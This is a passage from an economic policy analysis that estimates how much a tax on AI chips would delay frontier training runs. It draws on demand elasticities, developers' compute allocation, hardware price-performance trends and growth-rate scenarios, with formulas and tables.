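where d measures the eager buyer's patience on a scale from 0 to 1. If y is 2 and x is 1, a very patient buyer with d = 0.9 will pay only 1.1, while an impatient one with d = 0.2 will pay 1.8. Patient customers therefore hold Nvidia's price down, and reading the elasticity off its margin makes demand look more elastic than it is. Frontier developers in a race can't afford to be patient, so for them the effect is probably small.

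The errors run in both directions, so Nvidia's margin is weak evidence for a figure as precise as 1.33. But it makes a long-run elasticity far below 1 harder to believe, because Nvidia would then be passing up large, easy profits for years.

### Cheaper compute and total spending

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The same may be true of compute. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, the low training cost led many people to expect weaker demand for chips. Soon afterwards, Epoch AI wrote that it expected better algorithms to increase spending on compute instead, because each training run yields a more capable model and cheaper AI can take over more human work. Computing hardware then accounted for about 0.6 percent of American GDP and labour for about 60 percent. If AI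 could do every job, Epoch AI argued, spending on compute might rise about a hundredfold relative to the economy.

Whether a lower price raises total spending depends on e. Spending is price times quantity, so if e is constant it changes in proportion to

price^(1 − e)

When the price halves, spending rises by 41 percent if the elasticity e is 1.5, stays the same if e is 1, and falls by 29 percent if e is 0.5. If cheaper compute raises spending, e must be above 1, so a tax that doubled the price would cut purchases by more than half, at least for the same demand over the same period.

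The two claims can both be true over different periods. Contracts and half-finished data centres may keep purchases nearly fixed for the first year, while over five years companies can redesign their products and cancel whole sites. A tax would then reduce purchases only slightly at first, but much more after several years.

Demand may also have grown for reasons unrelated to price, in which case rising spending is weak evidence about e. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while better algorithms made training cheaper, but Demirer and colleagues' data suggest that something other than price increased demand. Token use grew enormously even though the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, but customers moved to better models, which kept the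 average price up.

Sometimes a lower price itself causes demand to shift. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that as tokens become cheaper, companies adopt more complex AI agents, which use many more tokens. If agents spread because tokens are cheap, a tax would slow their spread, and the long-run elasticity should include that effect. But most of the growth in token use would happen even with a tax if agents spread because models became good enough to run them.

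The history of ordinary computers is a reason to be cautious about assuming a constant e. Epoch AI notes that computing grew from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1 percent of GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the rest of the economy even though it kept getting cheaper. Taken at face value, this means that e was above 1 before 2000 and below 1 afterwards. Epoch AI suggests that consumer markets became saturated. Frontier developers don't seem close to that point, since they still can't get all the compute they want.

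### A range for e

These ranges are a judgement, since no statistical estimate measures the right buyers and the right product over the right period.

For the first year after a tax, a reasonable range for e is 0.2 to 0.8, with 0.5 as the central value. Meta's behaviour in 2026 suggests that a large buyer may hardly cut its purchases for some months, but the low end is above 0 because developers can still postpone some orders and use their existing machines more. The high end is below 1 because the best short-run estimate, 1.11 for individual providers on OpenRouter, overstates the response of the whole market.

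After three years or more, once most buyers have renewed their contracts and revised their building plans, an elasticity of 0.7 to 1.6 is more plausible, with a central value of 1. The low end allows for developers that need a minimum amount of compute to compete, and the high end is close to the estimates for business computers. The simple model of a contest between rivals gives exactly 1, and the indirect evidence falls both above and below 1.

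The table applies these values to increases of 15 and 60 percent in the cost of compute, which are about the largest increases that chip taxes of 25 and 100 percent, respectively, would cause.

| Period | e | Fall in purchases if compute costs 15% more | Fall in purchases if compute costs 60% more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First year, low | 0.2 | 3% | 9% |
| First year, central | 0.5 | 7% | 21% |
| First year, high | 0.8 | 11% | 31% |
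| Three years or more, low | 0.7 | 9% | 28% |
| Three years or more, central | 1.0 | 13% | 38% |
| Three years or more, high | 1.6 | 20% | 53% |

The first-year range assumes that developers can still raise money. If financing were tighter than in autumn 2026, e could be 1 or more from the start.

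## How developers can protect their largest training runs

A developer that has 30 percent less compute can protect its largest training run by cutting experiments and service to customers, training for longer, keeping old chips in use, or outbidding other users of AI chips. All of these steps have drawbacks, most of which get worse if the developer has to repeat the step for its next model.

### How developers divide their compute

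The final training run produces the model a developer releases. Before it starts, the developer runs experiments at various sizes, generates artificial training data, and trains models it never releases. The compute used for all of this, including the final run, counts as research and development (R&D) compute. The developer uses the rest of its compute for inference, which serves customers.

A common estimate is that final training runs take about 10 percent of R&D compute. The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, uses this figure but warns that it rests mainly on one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two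 years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute, for an R&D total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs of OpenAI's models from that period cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of the total.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, or about 12 percent without MiniMax's video models. Both companies spend a small fraction of what OpenAI does, so they are weak evidence about frontier developers. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending.

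Ten percent of R&D compute is a smaller share of total compute, which also includes inference. Final training runs took about 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. The split between R&D and serving customers has since changed, in different directions at different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

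| Developer and period | Compute bill | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most | under a third |

A developer's largest run also takes up a larger share of its chips while it is under way than it does averaged over the year. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest run of 2024, used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. OpenAI's fleet grew that year from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 386,000, so it had perhaps 200,000 in the summer. The run may therefore have occupied between a fifth and a half of the fleet for several months.

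### Taking compute from experiments and customers

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and its largest run takes 10 of them. If its total falls to 70, it can still give the run 10 by cutting everything else from 90 to 60, which is a third. In general,

cut in other uses = fall in total compute ÷ (1 − the run's share)

If the run takes 40 percent of the fleet, the same 30 percent fall halves the compute left for other uses until the run ends.

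The developer also has to decide which other uses to cut. In the table, half of its compute initially serves customers, as OpenAI's did in 2025.

| What the developer protects | Largest run | Experiments | Serving customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the tax | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| The run only | 10 | 27 | 33 |
| The run and its customers | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| The run and its experiments | 10 | 40 | 20 |
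| Nothing, with equal cuts | 7 | 28 | 35 |

Cutting the compute that serves customers is expensive. Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If less than a third of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than $6. Serving a third fewer requests could cost Anthropic up to $3.9 billion in revenue a quarter, about four times its operating profit at the time.

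The actual loss of revenue would probably be smaller. A developer would first cut service to free users and its least profitable customers. Under a worldwide tax, its competitors would also have less to sell, so prices would rise. If the elasticity of demand for AI services as a whole is 1, higher prices would fully offset the lower volume.

Experiments are easier to cut because they bring in no immediate revenue. But if the developer cuts nothing from the compute that serves customers, it must cut experiments by three quarters, which slows the algorithmic progress that later models depend on. The protected run could also produce a weaker model than planned, even at its planned size, because researchers use small experiments to find out which methods work before committing a large cluster to them for months.

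Copying competitors would replace only some of the lost experiments. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from the companies ahead of them, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A worldwide tax would also leave fewer new discoveries to copy.

Developers may be unable to move some inference compute to training, because they might not control the machines, even when they pay for them. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Serving the models this way took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

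A developer that could keep its largest run at full size might still choose to shrink it. If it divided its compute sensibly before the tax, the last chip it gave to the run was worth about as much as the last chip it gave to experiments or customers, so losing 30 percent of its chips is a reason to cut all three. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, the simplest assumption economists use for this kind of problem, each use keeps its share of the total, so the run also shrinks by 30 percent. The developer would cut the run by less if, for instance, a new model had to be clearly better than the last one to be worth releasing.

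Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had plenty of compute, but a larger run would have taken more time, and the company was under pressure to release a model.

A developer can also move compute from experiments to its final training runs. If final runs take 10 percent of its R&D compute, it could lose 30 percent of its chips and still train a model several times larger than planned by giving up most of its experiments. For this reason, felipecalerof, who favours taxing and capping developers' R&D compute, would also limit the size of single runs, which a chip tax alone does not do.

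### Training for longer and keeping old chips

With 30 percent fewer chips, a training run of the same size takes 43 percent longer. If GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days to train, it would have taken between 129 and 236 days, a short delay of roughly six to ten weeks.

Training for longer keeps the chips busy for extra weeks, so the developer still has to give up experiments or start its next run later. But it gains flexibility because it doesn't have to free up as many chips at once. It also takes a commercial risk, because a competitor may release a model first and the methods chosen at the start of the run get older while it continues. A worldwide tax would reduce that risk somewhat by slowing competitors' runs as well.

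Keeping old chips longer adds little compute when a developer's fleet is growing quickly. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts and already keeps chips for several years. Its fleet at the end of 2023 was equivalent to 6 percent of its fleet two years later, so keeping two-year-old chips that it would otherwise have retired would add about 6 percent to its compute. If its compute had only doubled each year, the figure would have been 25 percent. Old chips also use more electricity per operation and take up space that new ones could fill. Their best use is probably to run experiments and serve customers, which frees newer chips for the largest run.

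### Outbidding other users

A developer can avoid some of these cuts by getting a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and xAI) together probably used under half.

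The total for the five is uncertain, partly because Google and Meta don't disclose how much of their compute goes to frontier AI. Epoch AI's central estimates from September add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. If new chips take about three months to install, the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s was running worldwide, and the five used 38 percent of that. If installation takes six months, the worldwide total was only 12 million, and the five used 51 percent. The rest goes to cloud customers, smaller AI developers, the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, and models for fields such as biology and robotics.

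The formula for moving compute within a company also works for the whole world. Suppose a tax reduces the world's AI compute by 30 percent. A developer with 12 percent of the total can keep all of its compute if everyone else gives up 34 percent of theirs. If five developers with 38 percent between them want to keep all of their compute, everyone else has to give up 48 percent.

Some users would readily give up compute because their projects are barely profitable at today's prices. Others, such as Meta and Google, would not, because recommending content and advertisements is a core business for them, and both own their chips. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

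Anthropic got a great deal of compute from a competitor in 2026. In May it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing which says that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had two such agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Deals like this don't increase the leading developers' total compute, but they can still protect the largest training runs, because the size of those runs depends on how much compute one company can assemble.

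Outbidding others also costs a lot. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion. About $5 billion of that went to more expensive short-term compute, which helped push the company into a loss. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

As the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute grows, they will have fewer other users to outbid. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If the world's compute then fell by 30 percent, they would lose at least an eighth of theirs, even if they had all the compute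 that remained.

The two companies could reach that point sooner. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continues, the world's total AI computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. If the companies still quadrupled their compute every year, their share of the total would double in about 18 months, or even faster if a tax slowed chip production.

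### Protecting one run and protecting several

To protect a single run, a developer can postpone experiments, turn away some customers and overpay for short-term capacity. Doing this for every new model is harder, partly because the shortfall grows as contracts expire. The earlier central estimates were that a 100 percent tax borne entirely by buyers would cut chip purchases by 21 percent in the first year and by 38 percent after three years or more. If total compute fell by the same percentages, protecting a run that uses 10 percent of the original total would reduce the compute for other uses by 23 percent at first and 42 percent later. Lost revenue would also leave the developer less money for its next chip purchase.

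The largest runs may take up a growing share of developers' compute even without a tax. In an essay on how long it takes to build data centres and chip factories, Epoch AI estimated from mid-2025 figures that giving the largest runs a bigger share of total compute could sustain their fivefold annual growth for only one or two more years. If a run starts at 10 percent of a developer's compute and grows fivefold each year while the total triples, it uses 46 percent of the total after three years. If the total then fell by 30 percent and the run kept all its compute, other uses would lose more than half of theirs.

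No developer has published data showing how far it would protect its largest run. A reasonable guess is that in the first year the run would shrink by about half the percentage that total compute does, midway between full protection and equal cuts. After three years or more, it would probably shrink by at least four fifths of total compute's percentage decline. Under the central estimates above, the largest run would be about 10 percent smaller than without the tax in the first year, and 30 to 38 percent smaller by the later period.

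## Converting a tax rate into years of delay

A tax that shrinks the largest training run delays a run of the original size until growth makes up the loss. The delay lasts months if the largest runs are growing fast and years if they are growing slowly.

### The delay formula

Let G be the factor by which the compute of the largest run grows each year without the tax. If today's largest run uses an amount S, the largest run t years from now will use

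S × G^t

The tax raises the cost of compute by a factor p. A developer with price elasticity e then buys p^(−e) times as much compute as it otherwise would have. If its largest run shrinks in the same proportion, that run uses

S × G^t × p^(−e)

The delay, d, is the time that growth needs to make up the loss, which means that G^d = p^e. Therefore

delay in years = e × ln(p) ÷ ln(G)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the cost of compute doubles, developers keep to their budgets (e = 1), and the largest runs quadruple in size every year. The delay is ln(2) ÷ ln(4), or half a year, because a year of growth is worth two doublings and the tax has cancelled one.

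The formula doesn't include today's size, S, so as long as G stays the same, the tax delays a run twice the current size by as much as a run a hundred times the current size. Doubling e doubles the delay, but doubling the tax rate increases it by less. To double the delay from a 100 percent tax, a government would have to raise the rate to 300 percent, which doubles the cost of compute a second time.

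This is the delay once the tax has had its full effect. It is shorter in the first year or two, while untaxed chips still do much of the work and old contracts keep purchases up. It is also shorter if developers protect their largest run at the expense of other uses. In that case it is easier to start from the shortfall, the proportion by which the run shrinks:

delay in years = −ln(1 − shortfall) ÷ ln(G)

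### How fast chips improve

A developer with a fixed budget could still train a larger model each year, because chips keep getting better for the money. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

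To get this figure, Epoch AI took 24 kinds of chip and, for each quarter from 2023 through 2025, divided the total performance of the chips sold by their total price, so chips that sold more count for more. Performance is the peak speed on the specification sheet, adjusted for the number of bits in each operation. Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Those two end points imply growth of about 40 percent a year. The 49 percent comes from an exponential curve fitted to all 12 quarters, which is steeper because nearly all the improvement came between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, with little change before or after.

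Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of the gain arrives with new generations because existing chips get cheaper slowly. According to Epoch AI, the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Three years of data include only one big change of generation, which is weak evidence for a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is also about 49 percent a year over nine years.

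The data stop before the price rises of 2026. Nvidia's planned increase of 15 to 17 percent for servers would cancel four or five months of progress at the 49 percent rate. The data also cover only chips, and buildings, networking and electricity may not get cheaper per unit of computing at the same speed.

Earlier estimates showed slower improvement. Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for processors common in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the best value available each month. Epoch AI concluded at the time that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible, though the results it collected from other researchers ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. In a later study of how long training runs last, Epoch AI estimated that performance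 per dollar grew 35 percent a year, which means it doubled every 2.3 years.

By these figures, doubling the price of compute cancels about two years of hardware progress, or closer to 21 months with the newest estimate.

### When the two-year rule applies

The rule is correct for a developer that spends the same amount every year, regardless of prices. Its runs grow only because hardware improves, so G is 1.49, and if the price doubles, the developer has to wait for performance per dollar to double.

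A fixed budget can still grow over time, because "fixed" means only that the budget doesn't respond to price. Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 billion on compute this year and $35 billion next year, and sticks to both sums when the price doubles. This year it gets half the compute it had planned. Next year it has 3.5 times as much money, and each dollar buys 49 percent more, so it gets 5.2 times as much compute as this year. If its budget grows smoothly, it reaches each planned level of compute about five months late. Applying the two-year rule here would overestimate the delay fourfold.

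Even if spending froze tomorrow, growth in computing power would take a while to fall to the rate at which hardware improves. Epoch AI points out that flat spending can keep expanding the stock of chips for years, since each year's purchases add to those already running. For example, if a stock has just tripled, two thirds of it is new. Spending the same sum again on chips that are 49 percent better value would add about as much computing power as the whole existing stock, doubling it. The stock would then grow by about 74 percent the following year and 63 percent the year after, assuming nobody retires old chips. A tax that doubled the cost of compute would therefore cause a delay of roughly a year at the start of such a freeze, and 21 months only much later.

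### How fast the largest training runs grow

According to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

The latest figure for the runs themselves comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent confidence interval four- to sixfold), so it doubles every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. That fits with the hardware estimate, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, although longer training runs have also contributed. If the cost of compute doubles and budgets don't respond, the delay is 5.2 months at the central estimate, 6 months if compute grows fourfold a year and 4.6 months if it grows sixfold.

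There is little recent evidence for the fivefold trend. Developers of closed models have published little about their training compute since early 2025, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The largest runs also don't always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 55 percent a year, hardly more than hardware improvements alone would provide. Developers had found that they got more from post-training, the further training that teaches an already trained model to reason through problems. Expanding it took little compute because it had been so small. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, since post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the compute budget.

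The delay depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Doubling the cost of compute delays a buyer with a fixed budget by exactly one doubling time, so the last column also shows how long each quantity takes to double.

| What is growing | Growth factor per year | Delay if compute costs twice as much (e = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest training runs since 2020 | 5 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4 | 6 months |
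| Largest single data centre since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| New AI chips sold worldwide since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Training compute of leading models, 2023 to 2025 | under 1.6 | 19 months or more |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 | 21 months |

The first row is the natural choice today for a tax meant to delay the largest runs. The other rows become more relevant if those runs can no longer grow faster than the supply of chips.

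### Delays for three tax rates

The next table gives the delay in months on two growth paths. On the hardware-only path, budgets have stopped growing and G is 1.49. On the fivefold path, recent growth continues. The table assumes that chips are the whole cost of compute and that sellers absorb none of the tax, so the cost of compute rises by the full tax rate.

| Growth path | e | 25% tax | 100% tax | 400% tax |
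|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardware only | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 14.5 |
| Hardware only | 1 | 6.7 | 20.9 | 48.4 |
| Fivefold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Fivefold | 1 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 12.0 |

The delay is proportional to the elasticity, so each figure for e = 0.5 is half the one for e = 1. Moving from the fivefold path to the hardware-only path multiplies every delay by four, which is a larger increase than raising e from 0.3 to 1 produces.

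In practice a chip tax would raise the cost of compute by less than the tax rate. If chips make up 60 percent of the cost and their price rises by half the tax rate, with sellers absorbing the rest, the three taxes would raise the cost of compute by 7.5, 30 and 120 percent.

| Growth path | e | 25% tax | 100% tax | 400% tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardware only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
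| Hardware only | 1 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 23.7 |
| Fivefold | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Fivefold | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

On the fivefold path, a 25 percent tax now delays a fixed-budget buyer by about 16 days. That is too short to notice, since developers often move a release by more than that for other reasons.

The earlier estimates of how far developers would protect their largest runs give delays between those in the two tables. If buyers bore all of a 100 percent tax on chips, which make up 60 percent of costs, the largest run would be about 10 percent smaller in the first year and 30 to 38 percent smaller after three years or more. On the fivefold path, this would delay the run by about three and a half weeks at first and around three months later. If budgets had stopped growing, the later delay would be 11 to 14 months.

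Participants in an older online exchange about slowing AI reached a similar answer without a formula. One thought that taxing GPUs would obviously affect when advanced AI arrives. Another replied that effective compute was doubling more than once a year, so even a global surtax of 100 percent on AI chips would make only months of difference. That reasoning is sound for a buyer with a fixed budget, since the tax halves the compute they can buy and less than a year of growth makes up the loss. But it assumes that budgets will keep growing. Someone also asked where the growth rate came from and whether it referred to the largest runs or to the whole world's compute, and the participants didn't settle the matter. One reply reasonably noted that a few months could be worth having, and that a government that wanted a longer delay could set a higher tax.

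There are limits to what a higher tax can achieve. One participant in the exchange thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of controls so strict that the largest developers would lose over 99 percent of their effective compute. On the fivefold path, a 99 percent cut in compute delays a run by 2.9 years. A tax would have to make compute 100 times as expensive to cause the same delay for buyers with fixed budgets.

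### The tax needed for a one-year delay

Setting the delay to one year and solving for p gives

p = G^(1 ÷ e)

To delay a fixed-budget buyer by one year, a tax has to raise the cost of compute by the same percentage that compute grows in a year. That takes a 49 percent tax on the hardware-only path and a 400 percent tax on the fivefold path, again assuming the full rate is passed through to the cost of compute. Under the 400 percent tax, four fifths of what developers spend on compute would go to the government.

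| e | Hardware only | Fivefold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 278% | about 21,000% |
| 0.5 | 122% | 2,400% |
| 1 | 49% | 400% |
| 1.6 | 28% | 173% |

If chips make up 60 percent of the cost and their price rises by half the tax rate, the taxes for a buyer with a fixed budget become about 160 percent and 1,300 percent.

The 21,000 percent figure shouldn't be taken literally. Nobody has observed how developers respond to prices near that level, and a company that would readily pay 25 percent more can't pay 200 times as much. It would run out of money first, and e would rise to at least 1. The low-elasticity rows do show that no moderate tax could delay frontier runs by a year while budgets are growing quickly and developers are willing to stretch them.

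### A tax that rises every year

A one-off tax causes an initial loss, after which training runs grow as fast as before and stay the same number of months behind. A tax that keeps rising slows growth, so the delay gets longer with each larger run.

One natural design is to raise the tax just fast enough to cancel the improvement in hardware. If performance per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, the tax has to be 49 percent after one year, 122 percent after two and 231 percent after three. A dollar then buys no more compute than it did before the tax began. For a fixed-budget buyer on the fivefold path, growth falls to 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4-fold a year. The delay to a run M times the current size is

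delay in years = ln(M) ÷ ln(3.36) − ln(M) ÷ ln(5)

Training runs would reach 100 times today's size in 2.9 years without the tax and 3.8 years with it, a delay of about 11 months. The delay in reaching ten times today's size would be half as long. With e = 0.3, growth falls only to 4.4-fold a year, and the delay in reaching 100 times today's size is less than three months.

The rising tax delays a run no longer than a one-off tax at the same rate would. The rate reaches 356 percent by the time of the hundredfold run, and a one-off tax of 356 percent would have delayed that run by the same 11 months. But the one-off tax delays every run by 11 months, including the next one, while the rising tax hardly affects the next run and gives companies time to adjust.

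If budgets had stopped growing, the rising tax would have a much stronger effect. Hardware improvements would be the only source of growth, and the tax would cancel all of it, so a buyer's largest run would never get bigger.

A legislature could make the tax rate rise each year without passing new laws by charging a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum per unit of computing performance. If the sum equals today's price per unit, the tax starts at 100 percent. As chips improve, the untaxed price per unit falls while the sum stays the same, so the tax rises to 149 percent of the price after one year and 222 percent after two. On the fivefold path, this tax would delay the hundredfold run by about 13 months, compared with five months under a tax that stayed at 100 percent.

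Even a one-off tax could slow the growth of training runs somewhat if smaller runs led to weaker products, lower revenue and smaller budgets. If growth fell from fivefold to 4.5-fold a year, a run 100 times as large would be delayed another two and a half months. Competition makes this effect hard to predict, because a tax on every developer weakens all their products together, and customers may pay as much for the best model available as they would have paid for a better one.

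### Slower growth and longer construction times

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely, and the same tax will cause a longer delay once growth slows. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, whose length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch calculates that runs of more than about nine months are wasteful, because a developer could get a better result by starting later with better chips and methods. It expected runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers used more chips instead, and a doubling in the cost of compute would cause a delay of 6.5 months.

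The supply of chips is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold growth would require the industry's capital spending, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

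Developers' plans also point to slower growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) converted OpenAI's spending projections into computing operations and found that growth stays close to the historical rate until about 2028, then clearly slows. In the central scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the hardware for the largest run costs $200 billion by 2030, after which power and chip shortages limit investment growth to 20 percent a year. With hardware improving by 49 percent a year, G would then be about 1.8, and doubling the cost of compute would delay a fixed-budget buyer by 14 months. In a pessimistic scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion, which is the hardware-only path.

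Construction times are another reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI argues that investors won't commit to a much larger project until they have seen the returns on the last one, and that each larger project takes longer to build.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
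| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Wait for an upgrade of existing chip factories | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Wait for a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to construction time. In 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer construction times would delay it until about 2035.

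That reduces the average growth in spending from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year. With hardware improving 49 percent a year, compute would grow 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The delay from a doubling in cost would rise from seven months to ten.

So far the evidence for this slowdown is mixed. OpenAI's spending has since grown faster than 2.2-fold, and gigawatt-scale data centres still take only about two years to build. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But the largest sites now planned suggest slower growth. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and that Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless someone builds a larger site sooner, the computing power of the largest site will take about 11 months to double, compared with seven months since 2024.

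If construction time is the only limit, a tax may cause no extra delay. A developer that can afford a larger cluster but must wait three years for the building will wait three years with or without the tax, as long as it can still afford the chips. Slower growth lengthens the delay only if cost still affects how large a cluster the developer chooses to build.

When growth changes over time, the delay depends on growth just after the run's original date. Suppose runs grow fivefold a year until the end of 2028 and 49 percent a year after that, and that a tax has already doubled the cost of compute for fixed-budget buyers. A run due in January 2028 is five months late. One due at the start of October 2028 is about a year late, because three months of fast growth make up a little more than half of the lost doubling and slow growth takes nearly nine months to make up the rest. A run due in January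 2029 is 21 months late.

### Buying before the tax begins

Buyers who order early to avoid an announced tax end up with older, less efficient chips. A developer that needs computing power a year from now can get 49 percent more of it per dollar by waiting. Buying early to avoid a tax that adds 25 percent to the cost is therefore worthwhile only up to seven months ahead, or up to 21 months ahead if the tax doubles the cost. Interest and storage would shorten these limits, and the value of using the chips in the meantime would lengthen them for buyers with a data centre to put them in. Buyers would also wait for a new generation of chips due shortly before the tax.

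The effect of buying chips before the tax begins fades quickly. Suppose the world's computing power would triple each year without the tax, and buyers bring forward three months of growth. When the tax begins, they have 32 percent more computing power than they would have had, and the first runs under the tax may be on time or even early. A year later, the extra chips amount to 11 percent of the stock that would have existed without the tax, and after two years to less than 4 percent.

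A tax that rises each year gives buyers a reason to order early every year. Normally, a developer gains by waiting because prices fall. If the tax rises as fast as hardware improves, the developer gains nothing by waiting and does better to buy chips now and use them.

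## How delayed training runs translate into delayed capabilities

Algorithmic progress continues while a developer waits for chips, so a run that starts five months late can use newer methods and make up some of the lost time. It will make up less if the tax also slows the search for better methods.

### Effective compute

Effective compute multiplies the two sources of progress:

effective compute = A × C

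C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. If A triples, a run achieves what used to take three times as many operations. Suppose C grows fivefold a year and A grows threefold, so effective compute, C times A, grows fifteenfold. A 100 percent tax doubles the cost of compute, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets half as much, which delays each run by 5.2 months.

If algorithms improve threefold a year whatever happens to compute, the tax halves effective compute, and fifteenfold growth makes up the loss:

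delay = ln(2) ÷ ln(5 × 3) = 0.26 years, or 3.1 months

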